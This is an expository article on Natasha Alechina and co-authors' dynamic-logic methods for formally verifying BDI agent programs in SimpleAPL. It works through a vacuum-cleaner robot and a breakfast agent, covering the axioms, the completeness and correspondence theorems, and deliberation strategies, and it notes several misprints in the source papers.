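# Natasha Alechina's work on formally verifying BDI agent programs

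## Describing the agent: beliefs, goals, plans and the SimpleAPL language

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent program is written in terms of an agent's beliefs, its goals and the plans it has adopted. From 2007 the computer scientist Natasha Alechina, with Mehdi Dastani, Brian Logan and John-Jules Meyer, developed logics for proving what such a program will do when it runs. They worked with SimpleAPL, a small language they cut down from two existing agent languages, 3APL and 2APL.

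The philosopher Michael Bratman originated the idea of explaining action by beliefs, desires and intentions. *BDI Logics* (2015), a handbook chapter, describes intentions in Bratman's sense as special desires to which the agent is committed. In a programming language, by contrast, a belief is just an entry in one list, a goal is an entry in another, and an intention is a plan that the agent has adopted but not yet finished. The interpreter, the software that runs the program, selects actions that serve the goals, given the beliefs.

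When the work began, Alechina and Logan were at the University of Nottingham, and Dastani and Meyer were at Utrecht. Alechina has been Professor of Safe and Responsible AI at the Open Universiteit in the Netherlands since September 2023, according to the page *Natasha Alechina* of the ILLC, Amsterdam's institute for logic. She has continued to work with Dastani and Logan, and the Open Universiteit's profile *Natasha Alechina* lists a joint paper from 2025.

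The four authors presented their first logic in *A Logic of Agent Programs* (2007), at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. Two conference papers from 2008 deal with the order in which an agent runs its plans. *Reasoning about agent execution strategies* appeared at the agent-systems conference AAMAS. The other paper, presented at the knowledge-representation conference KR, grew into the journal paper *Reasoning about agent deliberation*, published online in 2010 and in print in 2011. The book chapter *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs* (2010), with F. Khan as a fifth author, gives the basic method in full. *Reasoning about plan revision in BDI agent programs* (2011), a journal paper by the original four, covers plans that fail. Alechina gave a talk on the same subject, *Reasoning about Plan Revision in Agent Programs*, in Leicester in 2012. *Verifying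 heterogeneous multi-agent programs*, presented at AAMAS 2014 by Doan, Yuan and colleagues including Alechina and Logan, deals with systems whose agents use different languages.

### Why prove things about an agent

In the book chapter, Alechina and colleagues argue that proof offers a degree of certainty that testing can hardly give, especially for autonomous systems in open environments. Even the very small vacuum cleaner agent described below has two applicable rules at its first step, and nothing determines which one it will use. A proof can cover every possible order of events, while a developer who watches the agent clean both rooms once sees only one.

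Alechina and her co-authors put beliefs and goals into the logic itself, writing Bp for "the agent believes p" and Gp for "the agent has p as a goal". One could instead verify an agent program as an ordinary program with ordinary tools, but they object that this throws away useful structure. If the belief and the goal were represented by two plain propositions, u₁ and u₂, the logic would treat them as unrelated facts, and a general principle such as "an agent never pursues what it already believes to be true" would be awkward to state.

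A SimpleAPL agent does no inference, so Bp is true exactly when p is in the agent's belief base, its stored list of beliefs. This departs from the standard logics of belief, in which an agent believes whatever is true in every situation it considers possible. Alechina and Logan, in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents* (2010), object that such an agent instantly believes every logical truth and every consequence of its own beliefs, and that no identifiable part of a real program corresponds to the "situations it considers possible". The SimpleAPL notion of belief is minimal, but one can check it by looking at the program's memory.

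### The vacuum-cleaner program

Most of these papers use the example of a robot with two rooms to clean. Logan's course slides, *Multi-Agent Programming* (2013), adapt it from Russell and Norvig's textbook. In the slides, vacuuming a room runs the battery down, and the charging station is in room 2.

The program opens with what the agent believes and wants at the start.

```
Beliefs: room1, battery
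Goals:   clean1, clean2
```

The agent believes that it is in room 1 and that its battery is charged, and it wants each room clean. Its belief base holds only positive statements. Under the closed-world assumption, the agent believes that any statement missing from the belief base is false, so it is never undecided about a statement. Since `room2` is missing, the agent believes that it is not in room 2, written `-room2`. Since `clean2` is missing too, it believes that room 2 is dirty.

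Belief update actions are the basic actions that change what the agent believes. The programmer specifies each one by a precondition, which the agent's beliefs must satisfy before the action can run, and a postcondition, which they satisfy afterwards.

| Action | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| `moveR` | `room1` | `-room1`, `room2` |
| `moveL` | `room2` | `-room2`, `room1` |
| `suck` | `room1`, `battery` | `clean1`, `-battery` |
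| `suck` | `room2`, `battery` | `clean2`, `-battery` |
| `charge` | `-battery` | `battery` |

There are four actions but five pairs of conditions, because `suck` has a different effect in each room. The authors require that no two preconditions of one action can hold together, so that an action never has two possible results. The precondition of `charge` does not mention room 2, where the charging station is, so under this specification the robot could recharge anywhere. Only the plan below sends it to the right room first. A proof takes the table as given, including any mistakes in it.

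Plans combine actions by sequence (a semicolon), by `if … then … else` and by `while` loops, and they may also include tests of the agent's beliefs or goals. The agent starts with no plans. It acquires them through planning goal rules, each of which names a goal, a condition on beliefs, and a plan to adopt when the agent has the goal and the condition holds:

```
clean1 <- battery  | if room1 then {suck} else {moveL; suck}
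clean2 <- battery  | if room2 then {suck} else {moveR; suck}
       <- -battery | if room2 then {charge} else {moveR; charge}
```

For instance, an agent with the goal `clean1` and a charged battery may adopt a plan to vacuum immediately if it is in room 1, or to move left first if it is not. The authors call the recharging rule reactive because it has no goal on its left-hand side, so beliefs alone can trigger it.

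### One cycle of a run

The operational semantics of SimpleAPL, the rules for how a program may run, describes a run as a series of configurations, with each step leading from one to the next. A configuration is a triple ⟨σ, γ, Π⟩, where σ is the set of the agent's current beliefs, γ the set of its goals and Π the set of plans in progress. The steps an agent may take also depend on its deliberation strategy, the policy for adopting and advancing plans. Here the agent finishes one plan before it adopts the next.

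At the start both cleaning rules apply, because both goals are present and the battery is charged. Suppose the agent picks the rule for `clean1`:

| Step | σ | γ | Π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `room1`, `battery` | `clean1`, `clean2` | empty |
| The rule for `clean1` fires | `room1`, `battery` | `clean1`, `clean2` | `if room1 then {suck} else {moveL; suck}` |
| The agent checks `room1` | `room1`, `battery` | `clean1`, `clean2` | `suck` |
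| The agent runs `suck` | `room1`, `clean1` | `clean2` | empty |

The last step does three things. It removes the finished action from Π, it updates the beliefs, and it drops the goal `clean1`, which the agent now believes it has achieved. In the notation of Alechina's 2012 talk, slightly simplified, running an action α on the beliefs σ gives

T(α, σ) = (σ ∪ {p : p ∈ post(α)}) \ {p : −p ∈ post(α)}.

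Under this formula, the agent adds every positive statement in the postcondition to its beliefs, then deletes every belief whose negation appears there. The book chapter and the paper on deliberation put a bracket in a different place. Read literally, their version never deletes a belief, so the robot would never stop believing that its battery is charged. The sentence beside the formula in both papers makes the intended meaning clear, and the 2012 version is correct.

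Only the recharging rule now applies. The robot moves right and charges. The rule for `clean2` then fires, the robot vacuums room 2, and no goals remain.

Nothing went wrong in this run, but the papers differ on what should happen when an action's precondition fails. In the 2008 paper on execution strategies, the plan halts but stays in Π, whereas in the paper on deliberation the agent discards the whole plan.

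### Why a belief cannot also be a goal

A goal in SimpleAPL is a situation to bring about, so an agent that believes p cannot have p as a goal. Likewise, if p is not in the belief base, the agent believes −p under the closed-world assumption and cannot have −p as a goal. The programmer must choose initial beliefs and goals that satisfy this constraint, and each belief update preserves it by deleting from the goal base γ any goals that the new beliefs make true.

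The rules of SimpleAPL remove goals but never add them. The vacuum cleaner starts with `battery` among its beliefs, so `battery` cannot be a goal at the start, and it cannot become one when the battery runs down. Recharging therefore needs a reactive rule. An agent also doesn't have to achieve all its goals at the same time. It could reach one goal, drop it, undo the result while pursuing another, and finish with an empty list of goals, γ. The vacuum cleaner avoids this only because none of its actions makes a room dirty. To show that both rooms end up clean, one has to prove something about the final beliefs, not just that γ is empty.

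### What SimpleAPL leaves out

An agent in 3APL or 2APL can do much more than one in SimpleAPL. Its beliefs can contain variables and general rules (the authors call this a first-order language), while SimpleAPL allows only fixed statements such as `room1`. It can also send messages, respond to events, revise a plan that has got stuck, and call abstract plans, which work like named procedures.

Alechina and colleagues say that the features they omitted in the deliberation paper pose no significant technical challenge. Their best argument is that variables can be eliminated, because 3APL assumes a finite number of objects and each general statement can be replaced by all its instances. With ten rooms, "room x is clean" becomes ten separate propositions. This is sound, but a relation between two rooms already needs a hundred, and the size of the description matters a great deal when using a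 theorem prover. The substitution also doesn't change the fact that a goal in 3APL or 2APL can be a conjunction, such as having two rooms clean at the same time, while SimpleAPL goals can't be combined this way.

The papers offer less reassurance about other missing features. The book chapter lists messages and events as absent without arguing that they are easy to add, and the 2008 paper leaves events to future work. The 2008 paper also counted rules for revising plans among the omissions that posed no great challenge. Alechina and her co-authors did later add such rules, but this took a separate research project in which they extended the logic with an explicit operator for having a plan.

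### Correct beliefs and successful actions

The largest simplification is the assumption that the agent's beliefs about its environment are always correct and that its actions always succeed. The reason for it, according to the 2008 paper, is that the programmer can then specify the conditions and results of actions purely in terms of beliefs, and the logic needs no separate description of the world.

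Suppose the robot's dust bag is full. When it runs `suck` in room 1, the postcondition still adds `clean1` to its belief base. The robot then drops the goal and goes off to recharge, and it never returns to the dirty room. Every step obeys the operational semantics. A proof that the agent ends up believing both rooms are clean remains valid, but it doesn't show whether they are actually clean. Logan's slides give the robot sensors that report whether a room is clean, but no step of the program reads them, so the belief `clean1` can only come from the agent's assumption that vacuuming works.

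The book chapter acknowledges this limitation and says it would be straightforward to fix by having each state in the models also record the state of the environment. The deliberation paper adds that preconditions and postconditions would then refer to the environment, and the agent could be wrong about whether an action's precondition holds or what its result was. Alechina and Logan sketch a general model of this kind, in which a state consists of the agents' internal states and a separate component e for the facts of the world. An agent's beliefs in this model depend only on its memory, so they may be false, and may even be contradictory if two temperature sensors disagree.

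None of these papers carries out the extension for SimpleAPL. When Alechina and Logan reach the vacuum cleaner in that same article, they return to axioms about beliefs and goals only, and the 2012 talk still makes the old assumption. The reply is right that the models have room for an environment, but the language would also need a sensing step, and any theorem about clean rooms would need a premise about how reliable the sensors and the suction are. Adding the environment would let the proof state the assumption explicitly, so that readers could see it and engineers could test it, but someone would still have to establish that it is true.

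### Propositional dynamic logic

The logics in all this work are variants of propositional dynamic logic (PDL), a logic for stating what holds after a program has run. If ρ is a program and φ a statement, the box formula [ρ]φ is true when φ holds after every run of ρ, and the diamond formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true when φ holds after at least one. For example, suppose the vacuum cleaner is in its initial state and ρ is `suck` ∪ `moveR`, which means "do one or the other". Then ⟨ρ⟩B`clean1` is true because the agent may vacuum, and [ρ]B`clean1` is false because it may move instead. The sequence `suck; suck` has no complete run, because the first `suck` empties the battery and the second cannot run. Every diamond formula about this sequence is therefore false, and every box formula about it is true, even [`suck; suck`]B`room2`, since there is no run after which B`room2` could be false.

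## Translating a program into logic and proving properties of it

Ordinary PDL has no built-in way to express beliefs or goals, so Alechina and colleagues replace its basic propositions with statements about the agent's belief base and goal base. Bp is true when p is in the belief base, Gp is true when p is in the goal base, and G−p is true when −p is in the goal base. Every other formula combines these using "not", "and", "or", boxes and diamonds.

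Negation works differently for beliefs and goals. Here c₁ stands for `clean1`, r₁ for `room1`, b for `battery`, and so on. Under the closed-world assumption, ¬Bc₁ expresses the belief that room 1 is dirty. But ¬Gc₁ means only that the agent is not trying to clean room 1. The goal of having the room dirty is written G−c₁.

### Belief as an entry in a list

The standard logics of belief credit an agent with every consequence of its beliefs, and they also define those beliefs in terms of the situations that the agent "considers possible". Defenders of these logics can tie such situations to a real program through interpreted systems, in which an agent cannot tell two states of the whole system apart if its own memory is the same in both. Alechina and Logan call this roundabout, because the agent's memory alone settles what it believes, yet finding out what it believes requires inspecting every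 state with that memory. The approach also credits the agent with knowledge that it does not represent. Suppose that the robot's memory has its present contents in only one state of the system, and that the lights go out in the next state. The robot then counts as knowing that the lights are about to go out, although nothing in it represents lights.

Alechina and Logan also report an objection to their approach from a standard textbook on logics of knowledge, which is that the belief operator has no interesting logical properties if belief is just a list. They reply that this is intentional, since any such properties should come from the agent's design. They grant that surplus beliefs do no harm if an agent only checks whether it believes p or not-p. SimpleAPL agents are close to that case, since their belief tests combine such checks using "and" and "or". So I think the worry about unlimited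 reasoning matters more for agents that draw inferences.

### From plans to PDL programs

The translation needs two PDL constructions besides sequence and choice. A test φ? continues if φ is true and has no run otherwise. The program ρ* repeats ρ any finite number of times, possibly zero.

| SimpleAPL | PDL |
|---|---|
| belief test `φ?` | φ?, with p written as Bp and −p as ¬Bp |
| goal test `ψ!` | ψ?, with p written as Gp and −p as G−p |
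| `π1; π2` | π₁; π₂ |
| `if φ then π1 else π2` | (φ?; π₁) ∪ (¬φ?; π₂) |
| `while φ do π` | (φ?; π)*; ¬φ? |

The definitions of `if` and `while` are the usual ones, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic*. In the `if` line, the tests always block one of the two branches joined by ∪, so there is no free choice between them. In the `while` line, the final test ¬φ? prevents the loop from stopping early, which the star alone would allow.

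For an agent that finishes each plan before choosing another, one cycle consists of applying a planning goal rule and running its plan. The translation of a rule is a test of its conditions followed by its plan, and one cycle is a choice among the rules. With s for `suck`, l for `moveL`, r for `moveR` and c for `charge`, one cycle of the vacuum cleaner is:

```
vac = ((Gc₁ ∧ Bb)?; ((Br₁?; s) ∪ (¬Br₁?; l; s)))
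    ∪ ((Gc₂ ∧ Bb)?; ((Br₂?; s) ∪ (¬Br₂?; r; s)))
    ∪ (¬Bb?; ((Br₂?; c) ∪ (¬Br₂?; r; c)))
```

The whole program is vac⁺, which means one or more cycles. To verify it, one describes the initial beliefs and goals with a formula φ and the desired result with a formula ψ, then tries to prove φ → [vac⁺]ψ or φ → ⟨vac⁺⟩ψ.

### The axioms

A proof also requires a description of what the actions do. Alechina and colleagues add five axioms to those of propositional logic and PDL. Below, pre and post stand for the translated precondition and postcondition of an action α, and ⊤ is a formula that is always true.

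- **A1:** Bp → ¬Gp. If the agent believes p, then p is not a goal.
- **A2:** G−p → Bp. If the agent wants p to be false, it believes that p is true.
- **A3:** pre ∧ Φ → [α](post ∧ Φ), where Φ mentions nothing that occurs in post. If the precondition holds, the postcondition holds after the action, and whatever the action does not affect stays as it was.
- **A4:** ¬pre₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬preₖ → ¬⟨α⟩⊤. If none of the action's preconditions holds, the agent cannot perform it.
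- **A5:** pre → ⟨α⟩⊤. If one of its preconditions holds, the agent can perform it.

A3 is the frame axiom. For `moveR`, one instance is Br₁ ∧ Bc₁ ∧ ¬Bb ∧ Gc₂ → [r](Br₂ ∧ Bc₁ ∧ ¬Bb ∧ Gc₂). The robot changes rooms, but its other beliefs and its goal stay the same. No axiom about dropping goals is necessary, because after the robot vacuums room 1, A3 gives Bc₁, and A1 then gives ¬Gc₁.

As printed, A3 is slightly too general. It allows Φ to be any formula that avoids the variables in the postcondition, including ⟨r⟩⊤, "the robot can move right". That formula is true in room 1 and false after the move, so A3 would make a false statement provable. Restricting Φ to formulas about beliefs and goals, as in all the chapter's examples, would fix this.

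### Completeness and correspondence

Alechina and colleagues announced two kinds of result in 2007, and the 2010 chapter gives the proofs. Theorem 1.1 of the chapter is the completeness theorem. With A3 repaired, the axioms prove exactly the formulas that are true in all the models. A model consists of states, each with a set of beliefs and a set of goals, and the transitions that the actions make possible. It describes what the agent can do, regardless of its planning rules.

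The completeness proof builds a finite model for any formula that the axioms do not refute, and the formula is true in that model. Most of the construction is standard for PDL. The new part is checking that actions in the model behave as specified. A5 ensures that a possible action has a transition, A4 excludes transitions for impossible actions, and A3 ensures that the outcome is as specified. Completeness is "weak", meaning that it covers single formulas and not infinite sets of premises. For example, the premises "p holds after n cycles", for every n, together imply that p holds after any number of cycles, but a finite proof can use only finitely many of them.

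Theorem 1.2, the correspondence theorem, connects the models with the running program. If the program and the model start with the same beliefs and goals, the program can reach a configuration with no plans in progress exactly when the model has a path, described by the translated program, to a state with that configuration's beliefs and goals. The proof first uses induction on the structure of a plan to show that the plan and its translation have the same effects, and then uses induction on the number of cycles.

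Completeness shows that the axioms fit the models, but a wrong translation of the program could still produce valid theorems about some other program. Correspondence ensures that the models are the right ones, but doesn't guarantee that properties derived from the axioms are true in them, or that true properties can be derived.

The authors typed the axioms into a prover by hand, and neither theorem rules out mistakes in that step. In the appendix's encodings, `charge` requires the robot to be in room 2, a condition missing from the program text. The prover was therefore working from a slightly different description of the robot, though the recharging plan makes the difference harmless.

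### Three cycles of the vacuum cleaner

From its initial state, the robot can begin with either room:

| | Room 1 first | Room 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle 1 | `suck`: room 1 clean, battery empty | `moveR; suck`: room 2 clean, battery empty |
| Cycle 2 | `moveR; charge`: in room 2, battery charged | `charge`: still in room 2, battery charged |
| Cycle 3 | `suck`: both rooms clean, battery empty | `moveL; suck`: both rooms clean, battery empty |

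After the first choice, exactly one rule applies in each cycle. When the battery is empty, the robot can only recharge, and after it recharges, only one goal is left.

Each step in the table corresponds to a short derivation. In the first cycle on the left, the test of Gc₁ ∧ Bb succeeds, and so does the test of Br₁. A5 then gives ⟨s⟩⊤, so the robot can vacuum, and A3 gives [s](Bc₁ ∧ Gc₂ ∧ Br₁ ∧ ¬Bb). Together they show that there is a run of one cycle that ends with those beliefs and that goal. Three such steps establish the first of these two properties, and checking both columns establishes the second:

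Gc₁ ∧ Gc₂ ∧ Bb ∧ Br₁ → ⟨vac³⟩(Bc₁ ∧ Bc₂)

Gc₁ ∧ Gc₂ ∧ Bb ∧ Br₁ → [vac³](Bc₁ ∧ Bc₂)

Here vac³ means exactly three cycles. Alechina and colleagues report proving both formulas with automatic provers. For formulas without a star, they used MSPASS, which Schmidt's *MSPASS* (2008) describes as fully automated. According to the University of Manchester's *MSPASS* documentation, the prover by default uses the standard relational translation, which turns an action into a relation between states in first-order logic. First-order logic cannot express "any finite number of steps", so formulas with a star need a different tool, PDL-TABLEAU.

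The authors call the MSPASS proof of the ⟨vac³⟩ formula "virtually instantaneous" but give no times for the other proofs. The speed is unsurprising because the encoding contains only four instances of A3, which follow the left-hand column: vacuum, move right, charge, vacuum. A diamond formula needs only one successful run, and a person had already found it. The box formula requires axioms for both orders, and the appendix has no encoding for it.

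They also proved a property called blind commitment:

Gc₁ → [vac⁺](Bc₁ ∨ Gc₁)

If the robot has the goal of cleaning room 1, then after any number of cycles it either still has the goal or believes that the room is clean. To prove this, Alechina and her co-authors first used MSPASS to show that one cycle preserves Bc₁ ∨ Gc₁. They then used PDL-TABLEAU to extend the result to any number of cycles, using the PDL rule that if A → [ρ]A is provable, so is A → [ρ*]A.

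A robot that never cleaned anything and kept its goals forever would also satisfy blind commitment. But a robot that cleaned room 1, dropped the goal and later tracked dirt back in would violate the formula, even though it had kept the goal for as long as it should.

Schmidt, who wrote PDL-TABLEAU, lists it as a prototype for formulas without nested stars. That is enough for the vacuum cleaner, whose plans have no loops. A plan with a `while` loop would put one star inside another in vac⁺. A person might get around this as in the two-step proof, by applying the rule for repetition by hand and leaving the prover with a single cycle.

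### Why the number of cycles matters

Specifying exactly three cycles matters. The formula [vac⁺](Bc₁ ∧ Bc₂) is false in the initial state because vac⁺ includes a run that stops after one cycle, when only one room is clean. The formula ⟨vac⁺⟩(Bc₁ ∧ Bc₂) is true there because vac⁺ also includes a run of three cycles.

Too many cycles cause a different problem. After recharging in the fourth cycle, the robot has a full battery and no goals, so no rule applies and there is no fifth cycle. As a result, [vac⁵]ψ is true for every ψ, including "both rooms are dirty", while ⟨vac⁵⟩ψ is always false. The box and diamond formulas both give the expected answer only for three or four cycles, and one must work out the number before starting the proof.

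One can avoid counting cycles by writing [vac⁺]([vac]⊥ → (Bc₁ ∧ Bc₂)), where ⊥ is always false. This means that whenever the robot has finished a cycle and cannot complete another, it believes both rooms are clean. The robot satisfies this formula because it reaches such a point only after the fourth cycle.

A box formula also does not cover runs that never finish. Alechina and colleagues describe the [vac³] formula as showing that the robot "is guaranteed to achieve its goal". That is true of this robot, but the formula alone does not establish it. If a programmer writes `suck; suck` by mistake for the case where the robot has the goal `clean1` and is in room 1, a robot that starts with room 1 gets stuck before the second `suck` and leaves room 2 dirty. That run never completes a cycle, so neither the ⟨vac³⟩ nor the [vac³] formula covers it. If the robot starts with room 2, everything works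 as before, so both formulas remain true even though the robot can get stuck.

To rule this out, one must also prove that the robot can finish every plan it may adopt. A diamond formula is enough for each plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ⟨ρ⟩ψ guarantees that a deterministic program ρ finishes with ψ true, because its only run succeeds. Each SimpleAPL plan is deterministic, and the agent's choices are between rules. For the faulty robot, the extra proof would fail at the plan `suck; suck`.

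In *A Verification Logic for GOAL Agents*, Hindriks (2010) notes that an earlier dynamic logic for 3APL assumed that programs terminate, and attributes this assumption to the use of dynamic logic. For the agent language GOAL, Hindriks uses temporal logic, which describes how things change over time.

### "Safety" and "liveness"

Alechina and colleagues call their box formulas safety properties and their diamond formulas liveness properties, but the formulas are weaker than these terms imply. In program verification, a safety property usually means that something bad never happens at any point in a run, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens in every run.

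A robot that could choose between cleaning and driving in circles forever would still satisfy ⟨vac⁺⟩(Bc₁ ∧ Bc₂), because the diamond formula shows only that success is possible. This is useful for detecting a program that can never work, but a customer would want a guarantee of success.

The box formula covers only moments when the agent has just finished a plan. For example, the robot should never be in a dirty room 2 with an empty battery. This requirement holds at the end of every cycle, so [vac⁺]¬(Br₂ ∧ ¬Bb ∧ ¬Bc₂) is true. But if the robot cleans room 1 first, it violates the requirement halfway through the second cycle, after `moveR` and before `charge`. This hardly matters for a vacuum cleaner, but checking only between plans would not be enough for a robot that must never enter a room while people are in it.

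We can describe an intermediate moment in PDL by writing out the unfinished plan. For example, [vac; ¬Bb?; ¬Br₂?; r]ψ means that ψ holds just after that `moveR`. Covering every intermediate moment requires a separate formula for each point where a plan could be interrupted, or a larger program that combines the unfinished plans.

In the 2012 talk, Alechina listed properties that hold along a path as one of the remaining complications, and pointed to Fahad Khan's Regular Path Temporal Logic (RPTL). Khan (2011), in *The Decidability of RPTL*, combines PDL's way of selecting finite paths with temporal operators, so that one can pick out the runs of a program and also describe what happens during them. Khan developed the logic with agent verification in mind and proved it decidable, meaning an algorithm can always determine whether a formula is satisfiable. The logic directly addresses the problem,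 but building a working prover would take further work.

### The cost of automating the proofs

Alechina and colleagues outline how a program could generate the axioms automatically. A1, A2, A4 and A5 are easy to generate because each needs one instance per literal, action or precondition. A3 is difficult because the unaffected facts that the proof will need are not known in advance. Their naive solution includes an instance of A3 for every complete description of the agent's beliefs and goals.

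If the robot always believes it is in exactly one room, then its beliefs about its location, its battery and the cleanliness of the two rooms can be combined in 2⁴ = 16 ways. With two possible goals, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations of beliefs and goals, so A3 has 64 instances for each action, or 256 for the four actions. For ten rooms, the same calculation gives about 21 million combinations.

The authors admit that this more or less reduces theorem proving to model checking, since the instances of A3 amount to a table of every transition. They had chosen theorem proving because provers for PDL existed and they knew of no model checker for it. In the 2012 talk, Alechina also argued that theorem proving is the harder problem but handles infinite domains more easily. This method loses that advantage because it lists every state.

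They suggest two remedies. One is slicing, which removes parts of a program that do not affect the property being verified. The other is to express frame conditions more compactly, as researchers have done in the situation calculus, another logic of actions.

A3 can be covered with far fewer instances, because if `suck` preserves Br₁ and Bc₂ separately, PDL can derive that it preserves both together. Each action therefore needs only one instance for each single belief or goal, or its negation, that it leaves unchanged. By my count, the vacuum cleaner needs 48 instances instead of 256, and the number no longer doubles with every new belief. However, the prover then has to combine the instances itself, and deciding whether a PDL formula is satisfiable can take exponential time in the worst case.

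## Accounting for the order in which the agent runs its plans

The expression vac⁺ has a deliberation strategy built into it: the robot finishes each plan before it adopts another. Many BDI agents work on several plans at once, and then the same program can succeed or fail depending on the order of the steps. In the deliberation paper, Alechina and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that wants to have breakfast and get to work. With shortened action names, its program is:

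```
Beliefs: home, raining
Goals:   breakfast, work

r1: work <- home      | if raining then {umbrella} else {sunglasses}; walk
r2: breakfast <- home | eat
```

All four actions require the agent to be at home. `walk` deletes the belief `home` and adds `work`, so the agent cannot eat once it has left. To achieve both goals, it must have breakfast first.

### Four strategies

The paper defines four strategies. A "step" is either an action or the evaluation of an `if` or `while` condition. A rule cannot fire again while its earlier plan is in progress.

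- Fully interleaved (i): the agent either applies a rule or runs the next step of any current plan, then repeats.
- Non-interleaved (ni): the agent applies a rule, runs the plan to the end, then repeats.
- Alternating, single action (as): the agent applies a rule if it can, runs one step of one plan, then repeats.
- Alternating, multi-action (am): the agent applies a rule if it can, runs one step of every current plan, then repeats.

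| Strategy | A possible run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | r1, r2, check rain, take umbrella, walk; eating fails | at work, no breakfast |
| (ni) | r1, check rain, take umbrella, walk; r2 no longer applies | at work, no breakfast |
| (as) | r1, check rain, r2, take umbrella, walk; eating fails | at work, no breakfast |
| (am) | r1, check rain, r2, take umbrella, eat, walk | both goals achieved |

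Under every strategy, the agent can also succeed by starting with r2, but only (am) has no failing run. If the agent starts with r1, it has to adopt the breakfast plan right after checking for rain and then eat in the same round as it takes the umbrella.

This guarantee holds only because the rain check uses up a round. If the programmer shortens the first plan to `umbrella; walk`, the agent can apply r1, take the umbrella and apply r2, which leaves walking and eating for the same round. The strategy does not fix their order, so the agent may walk first and miss breakfast.

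A more robust solution is to change the first rule to `work <- home and breakfast`, so the agent cannot plan its walk until it has eaten. The program then works under all four strategies. A developer who wants this robustness can concentrate on (i), since every run under the other strategies is also a run under (i).

Alechina and her co-authors believe that most interesting properties depend on the strategy, though they mention the option of looking only for those that hold under every strategy. They also argue that no strategy is best for all tasks. Under (ni), nothing can interrupt a delicate sequence of actions, but the agent cannot respond to a new goal until it finishes its current plan. Under the other strategies, it can deal with something urgent during a long task, but its plans may interfere with each other. Several agent platforms let developers adjust the strategy, and the later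 language meta-APL lets them program it.

### One translation for every strategy

In the 2007 paper and the book chapter, the authors wrote a different PDL expression for each of two strategies. A third strategy would have needed another expression and another proof that it matched the program's runs. From the 2008 paper onwards, they used one translation, ξ(Λ), where Λ is the agent's set of rules, and stated the strategy in separate axioms. They credit Mulder, Treur and Fisher with an earlier model that also expressed strategies as rules, in an executable temporal logic.

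The translation uses an interleaving operator, ‖, which merges two programs in every way that preserves the order within each. For example, (a; b) ‖ c can run as a; b; c, as a; c; b or as c; a; b. The breakfast program becomes:

```
K₁   = δ₁; ((rain?; umbrella) ∪ (¬rain?; sunglasses)); walk; e₁
K₂   = δ₂; eat; e₂
ξ(Λ) = K₁⁺ ∪ K₂⁺ ∪ (K₁⁺ ‖ K₂⁺)
```

Here δᵢ applies rule i, and eᵢ marks the end of its plan. For a larger program, ξ(Λ) is a union over all non-empty sets of rules, and each set contributes the interleaving of its repeated blocks:

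ξ(Λ) = ⋃ { ‖ᵢ Kᵢ⁺ over the rules i in Λ′ : Λ′ ⊆ Λ, Λ′ ≠ ∅ }

This expression allows far more runs than any one strategy does, and the axioms for a strategy exclude the runs it doesn't allow. The authors treat applying a rule as an action, δᵢ, so that an axiom can block it. They also give each plan its own copy of every action in it, so that an axiom can block `walk` in one plan and allow it in another.

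Interleaving requires a change to the semantics of PDL. Normally, the second action of `umbrella; walk` starts in the state where the first one ended. If the agent eats in between, walking starts in the state where eating ended instead. The deliberation paper therefore allows gaps in the runs of each part and discards any complete run that still has a gap.

The 2008 paper by Alechina and colleagues did not allow such gaps. It also modelled execution as repeating whole batches of interleaved plans, with at most one copy of each plan in a batch, so it could not describe an agent that recharges twice during one long plan. The deliberation paper corrects both problems.

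### Flags, and plans that fail

The axioms keep track of the agent's progress with three true-or-false flags for each plan:

- startᵢ is true from the moment rule i fires until its plan ends.
- stepᵢ records that plan i has taken its turn. Only (as) and (am) need it.
- failᵢ records that plan i has reached an action it could not run.

When none of an action's preconditions holds, an agent running under these rules discards the rest of the plan, but the PDL expression is fixed and still contains the remaining actions. The axioms therefore make the failed action set failᵢ and change nothing else. The plan's remaining steps then run without effect, and eᵢ resets the flags. For example, if the agent walks to work before eating, `eat` sets fail₂, e₂ clears it, and the agent still has `breakfast` as a goal.

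This fixes a weakness of the earlier logic, in which a robot stuck on `suck; suck` never completes a run, so box formulas don't cover it. Here a run with a failed plan ends, and box formulas cover it. In the 2008 version, which keeps blocked plans, they would not cover run (i) in the table above.

### Changing the strategy by changing the axioms

The fully interleaved and non-interleaved strategies have the same axioms except for the two about firing rules. Cᵢ means that the goal and belief conditions of rule i hold, and ⟨[ρ]⟩φ means that ρ has at least one run and φ holds after every run. In A9 and A11, φ stands for whatever stays the same when the rule fires.

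| | Fully interleaved (i) | Non-interleaved (ni) |
|---|---|---|
| When rule i can fire | A9: ¬startᵢ ∧ Cᵢ ∧ φ → ⟨[δᵢ]⟩(startᵢ ∧ φ) | A11: ¬start₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬startₙ ∧ Cᵢ ∧ φ → ⟨[δᵢ]⟩(startᵢ ∧ φ) |
| When it cannot | A10: startᵢ ∨ ¬Cᵢ → [δᵢ]⊥ | A12: start₁ ∨ … ∨ startₙ ∨ ¬Cᵢ → [δᵢ]⊥ |

Under (i), a rule can fire if its own plan is not in progress. Under (ni), no plan at all may be in progress.

The alternating strategies need more axioms because each action can be executed only in its turn. They keep A1 to A5 and replace the other five axioms of (i) with six for (as) and nine for (am). Under (am), for example, A25 stops a plan that has taken its turn from taking another until all current plans have had theirs and no rule is applicable.

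The last of these axioms, A27, has a misprint. It should prevent a rule from firing if its plan has already started, but it is printed with ¬startᵢ instead of startᵢ, so it prevents the rule from firing if its plan has *not* started. A26 allows the rule to fire in that case, so the two axioms together would make the agent's initial state contradictory. The condition on models that A27 is meant to express has the correct sign.

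### What the theorems establish

Theorems 1 to 4 are the completeness results, one for each strategy's axioms and models. As in the book chapter, they require φ to contain no boxes or diamonds. Otherwise, substituting ⟨δᵢ⟩⊤ for φ in A9 would imply that a rule can fire again immediately after firing, which would contradict A10.

Theorems 5 to 8 show that, under each strategy, the agent can reach a configuration exactly when the model has a path, described by ξ(Λ), to a matching state. The proof matches each step of the agent or the model with one or more steps of the other.

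The theorems are stated for any configuration, but they hold only for configurations with no plan in progress, because every run of ξ(Λ) ends with all its plans closed. The 2008 paper includes this condition in its theorem, while the deliberation paper includes it only in a lemma.

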